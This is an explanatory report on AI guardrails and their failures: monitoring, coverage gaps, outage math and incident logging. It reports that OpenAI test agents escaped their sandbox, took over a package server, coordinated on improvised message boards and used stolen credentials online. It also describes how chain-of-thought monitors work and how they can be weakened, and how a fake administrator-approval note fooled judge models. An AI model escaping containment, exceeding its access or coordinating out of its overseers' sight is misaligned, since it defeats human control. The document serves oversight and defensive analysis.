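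The usual reply is that the remaining barriers must then be stronger, just as a process plant needs a compensating measure before it bypasses a safety device. OpenAI's compensating measure was the sandbox. This was a reasonable choice, but by July OpenAI had evidence that the sandbox was not enough, since agents had got out through the package server in May and taken control of it in June.

OpenAI had removed several barriers from the test, and the test's design put unusual strain on those that remained, including the sandbox. To measure the most the models could do, OpenAI let agents work for far longer than its commercial products allow. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and METR notes that many of the tasks are impossible by the intended method. Agents with an impossible task and a large budget had a strong reason to look for another way to pass. Those 198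 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Above all, the argument justifies removing only guardrails that interfere with the score. A chain-of-thought monitor that reads an agent's reasoning and alerts a person doesn't change what the agent can do, so OpenAI could have measured the same ability with the monitor running. It could even have left the classifiers on to flag activity without blocking it, though they would have flagged honest work on nearly every task. A more useful monitor would ignore hacking inside the sandbox and look for attempts to leave it or to contact other agents.

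Some tests deliberately give agents internet access, so isolation is not available as a safeguard. In May OpenAI gave agents in a separate research run limited access to the web, and they used other people's exposed credentials to create pages on Hugging Face. OpenAI has found no link between this and the July breach. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has also reported unsanctioned behaviour by agents in cyber tests. METR links to that report when noting that improvised message boards have also appeared among other companies' agents. Dubach writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI describes the institute's incident as separate from its own. When testers allow internet access, they have to rely on live monitoring and a quick way to stop a run instead of isolation.

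### What has OpenAI changed?

OpenAI first removed the routes the agents had used. It blocked ExploitGym from running, took the package server out of the research environment and initially denied the sandboxes any outbound network access. It has since begun to protect high-risk tests with two separate layers of network isolation, so that an agent that gets through one still has to get through the other.

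On 18 August, OpenAI said it had paused one type of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, partly to extend its monitoring. By 26 August, it required chain-of-thought monitoring for every evaluation and every reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For models in the class of Astra, its next major model, the rule also covers all other tool use. Starting a test like July's without a monitor would now break this rule.

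Before an experimental model's first test, staff applying the rule have to guess whether it passes the threshold, because a company learns how capable a new model is by testing it. It would be safer to monitor every new model until the results are in.

It is also unclear how far OpenAI has carried out the rule. The technical report, published the same day, calls coverage of all work with tools a "goal" towards which OpenAI is "ramping up". Neither document gives the share of runs that were monitored before or after the incident, so outsiders can't calculate how much coverage has improved.

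OpenAI has also changed what happens after an alert. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the monitor finding something worrying, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. In June, by contrast, the run continued unless someone saw a need to stop it. Staff could still repeat June's mistake if they concluded that the behaviour was normal for a hacking test.

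When OpenAI announced these rules, it was still working on a system to end a test automatically if nobody responded. The incident of 20 September, described earlier, showed why such a system matters. Unlike in July, detection was available. Monitoring covered the training run and staff acknowledged the alert quickly, but there was still no effective means of acting on it because the automatic stop didn't work.

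OpenAI has also strengthened its models' refusals. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This should help in commercial use, but it would help less in a capability test where OpenAI had again reduced the refusals.

Wider monitoring coverage may also help less with newer models. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) explains that part of Astra's reasoning is not in ordinary language, so people find it much harder to follow. *Astra is hard to monitor*, another LessWrong commentary, quotes OpenAI's documentation, which reports that Astra did worse than before on standard tests of how well a monitor can follow its reasoning. OpenAI could therefore monitor every run and still catch less than it would have caught in July. Replaying the July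 records wouldn't reveal that loss, because those agents wrote their plans in words that a monitor could read.

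## Where are guardrails missing from part of a service?

A guardrail may work well on a company's chat app but be missing from its file uploads, its developer interface or its service in another country. Some of these gaps are oversights, where a company adds a new way to use the service and nobody extends the guardrail to it. Others are deliberate, a few of them for good reasons.

### How new routes escape an old guardrail

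Suppose a company launches a chat app and puts a classifier in the app's own code. Later that year, it opens a programming interface for developers, then lets them upload files, and a reseller starts offering the same model from its own servers. Each team tests whether its new route gives good answers, and the tests pass because the model can answer without the classifier. The classifier still covers only the app, so requests through the new routes bypass it.

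The company could have avoided most of these gaps by placing the classifier next to the model, where every request has to pass. That wouldn't help with the reseller, whose servers the company doesn't control, and it would help with uploaded files only if the classifier could read them.

A company can send all its requests through a gateway such as AISIX, but according to API7, no guardrail on the gateway checks the contents of files that users upload or download through it. If a guardrail blocks customers' home addresses in chat messages, an employee can still send the same addresses to the model's provider in a file. Setting the guardrail to fail closed does not prevent this, because that setting only applies when a check fails, and AISIX never checks the file.

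The operator is also unlikely to notice the missing check. AISIX records each file request, but it leaves the guardrail fields empty and doesn't mark the file as unchecked. Someone searching the records for blocked requests or failed checks would find neither and might conclude that the files were clean. API7 advises operators to screen files before they reach the gateway.

Batch processing could make this gap much larger. In OpenAI's batch interface, a developer uploads a file of perhaps thousands of prompts and then sends a short request that names the file. AISIX checks that request, but if it treats the upload like any other file, it never checks the prompts.

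When a model generates images, video or speech, the AISIX gateway checks the prompt but not the result, so it can miss a harmful picture produced from an innocent-sounding prompt. Coverage can also shrink after an update. On some routes, AISIX used to check the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, as a side effect of how it read responses. It no longer does, so it lets through a forbidden term that appears only in the reasoning.

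Microsoft's filter does not cover audio models such as Whisper. It checks a Whisper transcript if the customer passes it to a chat model, but not if the customer publishes it directly. Another of Microsoft's checks, groundedness detection, flags claims in an answer that the user's own documents don't support. It works in only four Azure regions, two in the United States and one each in France and Canada, and only on streamed answers. Microsoft's description of the filter covers only models it sells directly, so customers who get another company's model through Azure have to find out separately what protects it.

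### Grok on X, in the app and on the website

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, is available inside the social network X, in a separate app and on its own website. In the weeks before 9 January 2026, its image tool drew wide attention because users were getting it to undress women and children in pictures. The company then restricted the tool in one of these places at a time.

The first limit was a paywall. Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reports that by Friday 9 January, Grok was telling users on X that they needed a paid subscription to generate or edit images. The standalone app still let anyone generate them for free. TechSpot (2026) noted that the app doesn't share its images publicly, and suggested that X mainly wanted to get the edits out of its public feed quickly. By then many countries were investigating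 and the UK was considering a ban on X.

TechSpot (2026) later reported that even on X, the paywall stopped free users only when they asked Grok for an edit in a public reply. They could still edit images on X's desktop site, or by pressing and holding an image in the X app.

The German broadcaster DW quotes two more limits that X had announced by 15 January. The Grok account would no longer edit images of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for paying subscribers. X would also block all users from generating such images in places where they are illegal, including the UK. This geoblock applied to the Grok account and to Grok inside X. Matthews (2026) noted in The Washington Times that the announcement did not mention safeguards on the standalone website.

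| Route | 9 January 2026 | 15 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public replies to Grok on X | Paying users only | X says nobody can edit real people into revealing clothing |
| Other editing tools on X | Open to free users | "Edit image" button still open to free users |
| Standalone app | Open to free users | Still open to free users |
| Standalone website | Not covered by the paywall on X | Open to free users |
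| X, in countries where such images are illegal | No extra limit | X says it blocks all users from generating them |

When the Associated Press tested the new limits that Thursday morning, free users could still edit images with the "Edit image" button on X and on the standalone website and app, according to PBS's *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*. A free account in California could also generate pictures of people in bikinis. These results contradicted xAI's claim that only subscribers could create or edit images, but they were consistent with the geoblock, which applies only where local law prohibits the images.

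Other tests that week had similar results. Staff at The Verge could still undress people in images on the Thursday, Matthews reports. Paul Bouchaud, a researcher at the nonprofit AI Forensics, uploaded a photograph to the standalone image tool and asked it to show the person in a bikini, which it did. Bouchaud also found that the website produced nudity that Grok on X did not. At least some of the restrictions therefore seem to have been applied on X rather than in the image generator.

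X may still have been rolling out its changes during these tests, so the tests don't show how long the gaps lasted. Outsiders also don't know how xAI's software is structured. But a check on the image generator itself would have covered every route, so the company would not have had to find each button separately.

The paywall was also a poor substitute for a check on the images, because it limited access to subscribers without restricting what they could ask for. xAI's reason was that subscribers who broke the law could be held accountable. That might deter some people, but a subscriber who wasn't deterred could make the same picture as before.

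The geoblock has a different weakness, which is that X applied it according to the location of the user rather than the person pictured. Rachel Morrogh, who runs the Dublin Rape Crisis Centre, said in the Law Society of Ireland's *X's Grok restrictions 'a smokescreen'* that users in other countries could presumably still alter pictures of people in the protected ones. She added that users could easily get round the block with widely available software that hides their location. The first problem is more serious, because better technology for locating users wouldn't solve it.

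### Facebook stops scanning messages in the EU

Facebook had a regional gap, starting on a known date, in its tools for detecting child sexual abuse in private messages. The simplest of these tools, hash matching, turns each image into a digital fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of known abuse images. Other tools look for new abuse images or for signs that an adult is grooming a child.

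When an American company finds child sexual abuse material, it reports it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house, which passes reports to police in the country concerned. According to *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability*, a study of the companies' published figures, US law requires companies to report the abuse they know about but not to look for it. A company that stops scanning will therefore send fewer reports without breaking US law.

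On 21 December 2020, EU privacy rules for telephone services began to apply to email and messaging apps. The rules had no explicit exception for scanning messages for child abuse, and EU legislators had failed to agree on one in time. Facebook switched off its detection tools in response. According to the International Institute of Communications' *Child abuse detection scaled down in face of EU privacy rules* (2020), Facebook claimed that the volume of private messages on its service left it no choice. Microsoft made no change. Google, LinkedIn, Roblox and Yubo also publicly committed to continue scanning (NCMEC, 2022).

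NCMEC then compared EU-related reports from before and after the change. Reports fell by 46% in the first three weeks, 51% in the first six and 58% in the first 18. Campaigners still quote the 58% figure.

### What the 58% figure shows

The figure is good evidence that detection in the EU fell sharply, and NCMEC's annual totals support it. Reports about the EU dropped 47%, from 1,046,350 in 2020 to 555,831 in 2021. Reports worldwide rose by 35% over the same period, so a general decline in reporting can't explain the drop. If EU reports had grown as fast as the world total, there would have been about 1.4 million in 2021. The actual number was 61% lower.

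Abuse itself is also unlikely to have fallen by half, because a large share of offenders would have had to stop in the same week that Facebook turned off its tools.

The 58% fall covers all companies that report to NCMEC, not just Facebook, and some of them kept scanning. If their reports held steady, reports from the companies that stopped must have fallen by more than 58%.

The EU's temporary exception took effect on 2 August 2021, but reports stayed lower through the year, according to the Global Platform for Child Exploitation Policy's *Briefly*. Companies may have been slow to switch their tools back on, or something besides the law may have been reducing reports. NCMEC, which had campaigned for the exception, acknowledges that other factors may have affected the numbers.

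Nobody can work out how many children went unprotected from a 58% fall in reports, because not every missing report is a missing criminal case and estimates of the reports' quality differ widely. The Swiss federal police said just under 10% of about 9,000 reports they received in a year were criminally relevant. NCMEC disputed this after examining the images and videos in its 2020 reports to Switzerland, and estimated that at least 63% of the image-based reports contained graphic abuse. The two organisations may have been counting different things.

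Comparisons with later years need even more care because NCMEC asked companies to combine related reports into one, which lowers the raw count, according to the NZ Herald. After separating them again, NCMEC still found that incidents fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 29.2 million in 2024. It thought the most likely cause was Facebook's introduction of end-to-end encryption, which prevents the company from reading messages as they pass through its servers.

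Better data from the companies would settle some of these questions. The European Commission has found their figures so inconsistent that the exception's effect is hard to judge, and a second official report, in the Council of the EU's records, describes persistent problems in comparing them.

### The exception expires in 2026

The EU extended its temporary exception once, until 3 April 2026, while it negotiated a permanent law. The European Commission proposed another extension, to 2028, but Parliament wanted a shorter, narrower one, and talks with the member states failed. On 26 March Parliament rejected the proposal by 311 votes to 228, with 92 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* (2026). The exception expired a week later.

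The legal gap of 2020 opened again, but this time Meta, Facebook's owner, did not announce a halt. In Microsoft's *Reaffirming our commitment to child safety* (2026), Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap said they would keep their guardrails on and "continue to take voluntary action" on their messaging services.

Germany's federal police, the BKA, had expected a drastic fall in tips from NCMEC. The article *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* publishes the monthly figures the BKA supplied in June.

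| Month in 2026 | Tips received by the BKA | Share criminally relevant |
|---|---|---|
| January | 20,888 | 53% |
| February | 21,536 | 67% |
| March | 19,054 | 64% |
| April | 15,643 | 62% |
| May | 14,463 | 54% |

The monthly average number of tips in April and May was about 27% lower than in the first three months of 2026. It was only about 18% below the monthly average for 2025, because early 2026 was unusually busy. The drop included criminally relevant tips, which fell by about 30% between the two periods according to the German interior ministry's slightly different figures.

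The BKA's statements varied. *Niedersachsen wirbt für Alternative zu Chatkontrolle* reported that the BKA's president, Holger Münch, spoke of a "noticeable" fall after the exception ended. In late June the BKA said that monthly numbers often fluctuate and that it could not yet establish a concrete link. In *Keine Entwarnung* (2026), a BKA press release from the summer, Münch said the lapse had left a gap in detection. All of these statements would be consistent with a real fall whose cause is uncertain.

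Two months of data from one country are weak evidence that the companies' decisions mattered more than the lapse in the law. If the lapse alone had stopped detection, the fall in Germany should have been closer to the 58% seen in 2021. However, Facebook had begun encrypting messages at the end of 2023, so by 2026 its tools probably had fewer readable messages to scan and the company had less coverage to lose.

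It was also unclear whether the companies could lawfully continue scanning. The BKA thought they could now report only what they learned in other ways, such as from users' complaints or in moderated forums. According to *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise*, the companies relied on another EU law and their own terms of service. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove abuse images, argues in *EU Failure on Child Safety* (2026) that scanning was never explicitly prohibited but that the uncertainty could lead services to behave differently.

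The exception returned in July after a vote in Parliament to reject it fell short of the 360 votes needed at that stage. The Brussels Times' *MEPs amend surveillance rules, online abuse detection faces stalled progress* (2026) reports that 314 members voted for rejection and 276 against. The Council of the EU (2026) approved an amended version on 23 July, with Hungary opposed and Belgium abstaining. It took effect on 31 July and lasts until 3 April 2028.

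The new exception excludes end-to-end encrypted messages, according to The Brussels Times' *EU approves temporary law for online platforms to resume child abuse detection* (2026). In *The "Chat Control 1.0" saga* (2026), the digital rights network EDRi welcomes this as protection for encryption and treats the scanning of private messages as mass surveillance. Its concern has some weight, since between a third and a half of Germany's tips each month involved nothing criminal. The IWF proposes checking images against the list of known material before messages are encrypted. That would close the gap for known images without breaking the encryption, but users would still have their messages checked without having asked for it.

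### Oversight or decision?

A gap is deliberate if someone responsible for the service knew about it and chose to leave it. Facebook's halt in the EU was clearly deliberate, while the missing monitors in OpenAI's ExploitGym tests look more like an oversight.

Documentation can make it harder to judge whether a gap is a mistake. API7 states in its documentation that AISIX doesn't check files, so the vendor left this gap deliberately. A customer who hasn't read that page may believe that every route is covered and leak data as a result.

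Grok's gaps were probably a mixture of deliberate and accidental ones. X's announcement named the parts of X it covered, so leaving out the website may have been a choice. The open "Edit image" button was more likely a mistake or an unfinished change, because xAI had said that only subscribers could edit images.

To find oversights, an operator needs a list of every route to the model. The model server's records of incoming requests are a better source for this list than the product teams' memory, because a forgotten test system will appear in the records if anyone still uses it. The operator can then check each route for the guardrail by sending a harmless test message along it. To prevent new gaps, the operator could refuse to connect any new route until it has the guardrail or a named person has approved going without it.

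A company that deliberately leaves part of a service without guardrails has to justify the gap rather than find it. Facebook argued that the law gave it no choice. Other companies faced the same law and kept scanning, which weakens that claim, though Facebook may have faced a greater legal risk because it handled so many messages.

### One model with different safeguards

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards for different users. A company may have a good reason to do this, since a security team looking for holes in its own network needs the kind of help that a cyber classifier is designed to block. METR's investigators ran into this problem after the Hugging Face breach.

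If a company applied the same safeguards to every user, it would have to either frustrate legitimate users or give attackers the same help. Separate tiers let it keep strict classifiers for the public and relax them for users whose identity and purpose it has checked. This deliberately leaves a gap in the guardrails for those users, so the company relies partly on the access check to prevent misuse.

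The arrangement is therefore only as safe as the limits on access. Suppose a developer approves 200 organisations and 50 employees at each use the less restricted version, making 10,000 accounts in total. If criminals steal one account in 1,000 over a year, they get ten. That is few, but a capable attacker would try hardest to steal these accounts, and each gives access to help that the public version would refuse.

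An approved customer could also give others access to the less restricted version without any theft, by building a public chatbot on it. All of the chatbot's users would then get the relaxed safeguards, although the developer has checked none of them. The developer can forbid this in its contract, but it also needs a way to detect violations. For example, it could keep the strict classifier running in monitor-only mode on approved accounts, and contact a bank if its security team's account suddenly produced many questions about bomb-making.

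Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone can run it on their own computers. The weights don't include an external guardrail. Meta publishes one called Llama Guard, but each person or company that runs a model decides whether to install it, so hosting companies could offer the same model with different levels of protection. The weights do include the model's trained refusals, but a user with some skill can remove them by further training.

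There are still good reasons to release weights. A hospital can use the model without sending patients' records to another company, and researchers can study it in ways that a commercial interface doesn't allow. But the argument for separate tiers doesn't apply to released weights, because the developer can't check who downloads a copy or take it back. The case for release must therefore depend on what the model can do without any guardrail. Before publishing the weights, a developer should test the model with no guardrails and with its refusals removed, since some users will run it that way.

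## How much protection is lost when a guardrail is unavailable?

The amount of protection lost depends on how many harmful requests arrive while the guardrail can't stop them. With ordinary users, a short outage usually lets few through, and a surface the guardrail doesn't cover lets through more. But a user who knows where or when the guardrail is missing can get past it every time.

### A worked example

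A guardrail stops a harmful demand only if the demand arrives on a covered surface, the guardrail runs and can enforce its verdict, and the verdict is right. Let *C* be the coverage, *A* the availability on covered surfaces and *E* the effectiveness. Then

share of harmful demands stopped = *C* × *A* × *E*.

The product *C* × *A* is the guardrail's availability across the whole service. This example uses invented values of 0.90 for *C* and 0.995 for *A*. For *E* it uses 0.85, the share of violations in the curated set from *What Can Be Enforced?* that Llama Guard 3 flagged.

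| What happens to the demand | Calculation | Out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Arrives on a surface with no guardrail | 1 − *C* | 1,000 |
| Arrives on a covered surface but gets no check | *C* × (1 − *A*) | 45 |
| Gets a check, which wrongly passes it | *C* × *A* × (1 − *E*) | 1,343 |
| Stopped | *C* × *A* × *E* | 7,612 |

About 23.9% of harmful demands pass the guardrail, although the main model may still refuse some of them. A guardrail that ran on every surface all the time would let 15% pass, so unavailability accounts for the other 8.9 percentage points. The uncovered surface causes 8.5 of these and downtime causes 0.4. This operator should attach the guardrail to the missing surface before paying for more servers to prevent timeouts.

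The calculation assumes that the guardrail fails open. If it failed closed, the service would also block the 45 demands that got no check, but the 1,000 on the uncovered surface would still pass.

The value of *E* is uncertain because the curated set contains only 60 tool calls, some of them harmless. If half were violations, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 94% because of sampling error alone, and between 16% and 39% of harmful requests would pass. On the AgentDojo attacks, where Llama Guard 3 caught only 54%, about 52% would pass. An operator therefore needs to measure *E* on the kind of harmful requests its own service receives.

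The calculation also treats each demand separately, but an AI agent may try something else after a block. *What Can Be Enforced?* ran 389 AgentDojo attacks on an agent with and without a guardrail. Thirty-four attacks succeeded only without the guardrail, while five succeeded only with it because a block had led the agent into a different attack. The guardrail still prevented far more successful attacks than it caused, but counting blocked actions would overstate its benefit.

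### When users choose the gap

Coverage of 90% is an average over everyone who sends harmful requests. The guardrail provides no protection against a user who knows that the developers' interface lacks it and sends every request through that interface.

Suppose that a fifth of harmful demands come from such users and the rest arrive as before. The guardrail then stops 76.1% of the remaining four-fifths, or 60.9% of all harmful demands, and 39.1% pass. Those that pass probably include many of the most dangerous ones, since people with serious plans have more reason to look for a gap.

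Extending coverage from 90% to 99% would stop many casual requests, but it would not stop a determined user who could still reach an uncovered surface. Coverage estimates based on past traffic also become too optimistic once people learn about a gap.

Determined users can also reduce *E*. *What Can Be Enforced?* tested 11 language models as judges of harmful instructions, then added a short note to each instruction claiming that an administrator had approved it. For eight of the models, the share of violations missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points. Llama Guard 3 was not among the 11, so these figures don't give a new value of *E* for the example.

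### Why uptime misleads

Operators usually report availability as uptime, the share of time a service is working. A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so a 100-minute outage leaves uptime at 99.77%. But if a fifth of the month's harmful demands arrive during those 100 minutes, the guardrail's availability on demand is 80%. Lowering *A* from 0.995 to 0.80 raises the share of harmful demands that pass in the example from 23.9% to 38.8%.

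Ordinary traffic wouldn't concentrate a fifth of the month's harmful requests in the outage. If harmful requests were arriving at three times their average rate during the outage, it would affect about 0.7% of the month's total. For it to affect a fifth, they would have to arrive about 108 times as fast as during the rest of the month. That could happen if an attacker caused the outage, or if someone announced on a forum that the filter was down.

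*Meaningful Availability* (Hauer, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2020) describes similar problems with measuring uptime at Google. An outage at night counts as much as an equally long one at the busiest time of day, even though it affects fewer people. Thresholds can also hide failures. Google's agreement with customers of its G Suite office software counted a period as downtime only if the error rate for users exceeded 5%. By that rule, a guardrail that timed out on 4% of requests all month would have had 100% uptime.

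Measuring availability by requests instead of minutes would reveal those timeouts, but it wouldn't show how many harmful requests went unchecked, because most requests to a chatbot are harmless. If a service receives a million requests a day and ten are harmful, the guardrail could check 99.99% of the million and still miss all ten.

People may also behave differently during an outage. Hauer and colleagues point out that users who keep getting errors may give up, so counting failed requests makes the outage look smaller than it was. When a guardrail fails open, ordinary users see no errors and carry on as usual, while attackers who notice the failure may send more requests.

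Two guardrails with the same uptime can also give an attacker very different opportunities. Hauer and colleagues compare a service that fails for ten seconds at the start of every hour with one that fails for six hours once a quarter. Each is down for about 0.3% of the time. They consider the short failures a minor nuisance because users can try again. But when a guardrail fails open, an attacker can also try again until a harmful request gets through. Someone who has noticed the pattern can send one at the start of any hour, while the six-hour outage may be over before anyone outside the company discovers it.

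### How often do moderation services fail?

There is little public data on how much protection is lost when a guardrail is unavailable. OpenAI reported 99.99% uptime for its APIs from December 2025 to March 2026, but that figure combines 12 components. If it is a simple average, one component could have been down for about 2.6 hours in 90 days while the other 11 never failed.

Pingoru's *Elevated error rates and latency for Moderation API* (2026) reproduces OpenAI's notices about a fault in its moderation service on 23 April 2026. OpenAI was investigating by 16:44 UTC, had added capacity by 17:41 and declared the problem resolved at 17:57. IsDown's *Elevated error rates and latency for Moderation API* (2026) gives a similar duration, 1.3 hours, and reports that requests failed or timed out.

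If every request had failed for the 73 minutes between the first and last notices, the service's uptime for April would have been 99.83%. But "elevated error rates" could mean that 2% of requests failed, or 60%. The loss of protection also depended on how many customers' applications failed open, which OpenAI may not know.

OpenStatus tracks the same moderation service over the previous 45 days, which is too short to estimate how often rare faults occur. Research on outages has focused on the main models. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) classifies 156 serious incidents in services that run language models, and *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) compares incidents in generative AI services with those in other cloud services. Guardrails that run on similar servers probably fail for some of the same reasons, but operators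 will have to measure *A* for their own guardrails.

### Faults that nobody notices

All these figures leave out silent failures, which can last until somebody tests the guardrail. Engineers who design automatic protection for chemical plants face the same problem, because a broken shutdown valve looks normal until the plant needs it. They estimate the average unavailability with a simple approximation:

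unavailability ≈ *λ* × *τ* ÷ 2

Here *λ* is the failure rate and *τ* is the time between tests. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using RBD* derives the formula by averaging the probability that a component has failed over the test interval. Just after a successful test, that probability is zero. If failures are rare, it rises in almost a straight line to *λτ* just before the next test, so its average is half of *λτ*. A fault is then about equally likely to begin at any point between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval.

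Suppose a guardrail develops a silent fault on average once every 1,000 days. If it is tested every 30 days, it is unavailable 1.5% of the time (0.001 × 30 ÷ 2 = 0.015). With daily tests, that falls to 0.05%. A program can send a harmless test message every day at almost no cost.

The approximation assumes that the test finds every fault. *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests* (Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt, 2016) calls this assumption "overly optimistic for many applications". *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of technicians who test a gas detector by feeding gas through a special port, so they miss a blockage in the main ports. Similarly, an operator who sends test messages directly to a classifier would not notice if the application ignored its "block" verdicts, as happened with NeMo's pattern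 check.

Missing even a few faults can cancel out the benefit of frequent tests. Suppose the daily test finds nine faults in ten and the rest stay hidden until an annual audit. The faults the test finds contribute 0.00045 to the unavailability. The others occur only once in 10,000 days, but they contribute 0.0001 × 365 ÷ 2, or about 0.018. The total is about 1.9%, worse than the 1.5% from a monthly test that finds every fault.

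### Bypasses, repairs and timeouts

Operators also need to count the time they know the guardrail is off. Hauge and colleagues calculate this known downtime separately because plants often have compensating measures in place while it lasts. An AI operator with no such measures should add the time to the total. Switching a guardrail off for eight hours in a 30-day month, perhaps to test the service under heavy traffic, makes it unavailable for 1.1% of the time. If staff don't restore the guardrail properly, as happened with the switch at Buncefield, the planned bypass becomes a silent fault.

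Timeouts need different treatment because they may affect one request and not the next. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* explains that engineers developed the averaging approach mainly for hardware. It models software as having a fixed probability of failure on each demand. If three requests in 1,000 time out, testing the guardrail more often won't change that share, although adding capacity might.

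The table adds these contributions for one hypothetical guardrail. It assumes that harmful demands arrive evenly over time, so any given share of the time contains the same share of those demands.

| Cause | Assumption | Unavailability |
|---|---|---|
| Silent faults found by the daily test | Nine in 10,000 days | 0.05% |
| Silent faults found only by the annual audit | One in 10,000 days | 1.83% |
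| Repairs | Four hours each, with requests let through | 0.02% |
| Deliberate bypass | Eight hours a month | 1.11% |
| Timeouts | Three in 1,000 requests | 0.30% |
| Total | | 3.3% |

The total gives *A* = 0.967. With *C* and *E* unchanged, 26.0% of harmful demands pass, compared with 23.9% in the first example. The rarest faults contribute the most, so this operator would gain more from a better daily test than from eliminating every timeout.

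### Where the approximation breaks down

Engineers intended the approximation for equipment that is rarely needed. *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, limits it to systems that are needed at most once a year and at most twice between tests. A popular chatbot may receive several harmful requests an hour, which is far above the yearly limit.

The average share of time a guardrail is down doesn't depend on how many requests it receives, as Lundteigen and Rausand note for safety systems in general, but the consequences of that downtime do. If a storage tank needs its shutdown valve once a year and the valve is unavailable 1.5% of the time, the tank will overflow about once in 67 years. If a chatbot receives ten harmful requests a day and its guardrail is unavailable for the same share of the time, about 55 harmful requests will go unchecked in an average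 year.

Those 55 are a yearly average. Most years would have none, but with monthly tests a typical silent fault lasts 15 days, and about 150 harmful requests go unchecked in that time. An operator should therefore plan for a batch of 150 as well as for the average. For equipment in frequent use, the standards measure dangerous failures per hour instead, which shows how often such a batch is likely to begin.

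The assumption of a constant failure rate also fits guardrails poorly. It is a reasonable simplification for many mechanical parts, but software doesn't wear out. A guardrail is more likely to break when somebody updates the framework or changes its settings, so operators should test it after every change as well as on a schedule.

Adaptive users cause the most serious problem, because the share of harmful requests that arrive while a guardrail is down no longer matches the share of time it is down. Suppose a silent fault makes a guardrail unavailable 1.5% of the time, and harmful requests arrive ten times as fast during the fault because users have told each other about it. About 13% of harmful requests then arrive while the guardrail is down. Frequent tests therefore help more than the approximation suggests, because users have less time to tell each other about a fault that lasts half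 a day than one that lasts two weeks.

### Two guardrails with one cause of failure

Adding a second guardrail can reduce the time a service runs unprotected, but it helps less if one fault can disable both. If each is unavailable 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both are down together only 0.01% of the time. The overlap is likely to be larger when the guardrails run in the same service, because they often depend on the same gateway, servers or configuration file.

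Lundteigen and Rausand account for this with the beta-factor model, which assumes that a fixed fraction of each component's failures affects all the components at once. If that fraction is a tenth, each guardrail is down 0.9% of the time for reasons of its own and both are down 0.1% of the time for a shared reason. The chance that both are down is

0.009 × 0.009 + 0.001 ≈ 0.0011,

or about 0.11%, which is 11 times the independent figure. Shared failures account for more than nine-tenths of it, so making each guardrail more reliable on its own would barely help.

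*An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022), a study of digital control systems, attributes the failure of several components together to a shared cause and a coupling mechanism that lets the cause affect them all. For example, if two guardrails use the same access key, both stop working when it expires. The expiry is the cause and the shared key is the coupling. An operator may not be able to prevent every expiry, but giving each guardrail its own key with a different expiry date would keep one expiry from disabling both.

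If an operator tests both guardrails on the same day each month, both are most likely to have a hidden fault just before the next test. Lundteigen and Rausand give the chance that two independent components are down together as (*λτ*)² ÷ 3, where *λ* is the failure rate of each component and *τ* is the time between tests. This is a third more than the product of their average unavailabilities. Testing the guardrails two weeks apart lowers the chance that both are down together. It can also reveal a shared fault sooner, provided that a failed test of one guardrail prompts a check of the other.

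OpenAI's incidents suggest that moderation can fail along with other services. IsDown's *Increased error rates in Moderation API and DALL·E API* (2025) records simultaneous errors in the moderation service and an image generator on 9 April 2025. An undated OpenAI notice, *Elevated issues in labs, v1/images API, and v1/moderations API*, lists a similar combination of services. A shared cause seems likely, but neither incident establishes one.

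A failure that takes down both a guardrail and the main model is much less dangerous than one that takes down two guardrails, because a model that is down can't give harmful answers. A company loses this protection if it uses one provider's moderation service to check another provider's model, because the model may keep answering while the moderation service is down.

The tenth in the example is a placeholder. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) bases its beta factors for industrial safety equipment on operational experience. AI operators would need similar records of which guardrails failed together. Even those records would be a poor guide to deliberate attacks, because an attacker who can overload a shared gateway may be able to disable both guardrails at will.

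Two working guardrails can also make the same mistake. If each misses 15% of harmful requests, both miss 2.25% when their errors are independent, but the actual share could be anywhere from zero to 15%. *What Can Be Enforced?* gives similar limits for guardrails that block when any of several judges flags a request. An operator can measure how much a second guardrail adds by running both on the same harmful requests and counting how many get past both.

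## How can an investigator tell whether a guardrail ran?

The best evidence that a guardrail ran on a request is a record of the verdict it returned, made at the time. Some services keep no such record, or log only flagged requests. An investigator then has to infer what happened from settings, deployment records, performance graphs and interviews.

Suppose that at 14:07 on 3 March a chatbot gave a user instructions for making explosives, and the company found out on 20 April. The output classifier did not flag the answer. It may have classified the answer as safe, it may have failed to return a result, or the service may never have sent it the answer.

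### The record of the request

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that companies log the inputs and outputs of every component of an AI system, including its classifiers and other guardrails. The most useful fields here are the guardrail's name and version, the check's start and end times, the verdict, and what the service did with the verdict. The times show whether the verdict arrived before the gateway's deadline.

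If a log contains only alarms, an investigator can't tell whether a request was checked and found safe, the check failed, or no check ran, because none of these produces an entry. The service therefore has to log every check, including those that find nothing, and every request that had no check. The guardrail can't log a request it never received, so the gateway or application that should have called it has to log it.

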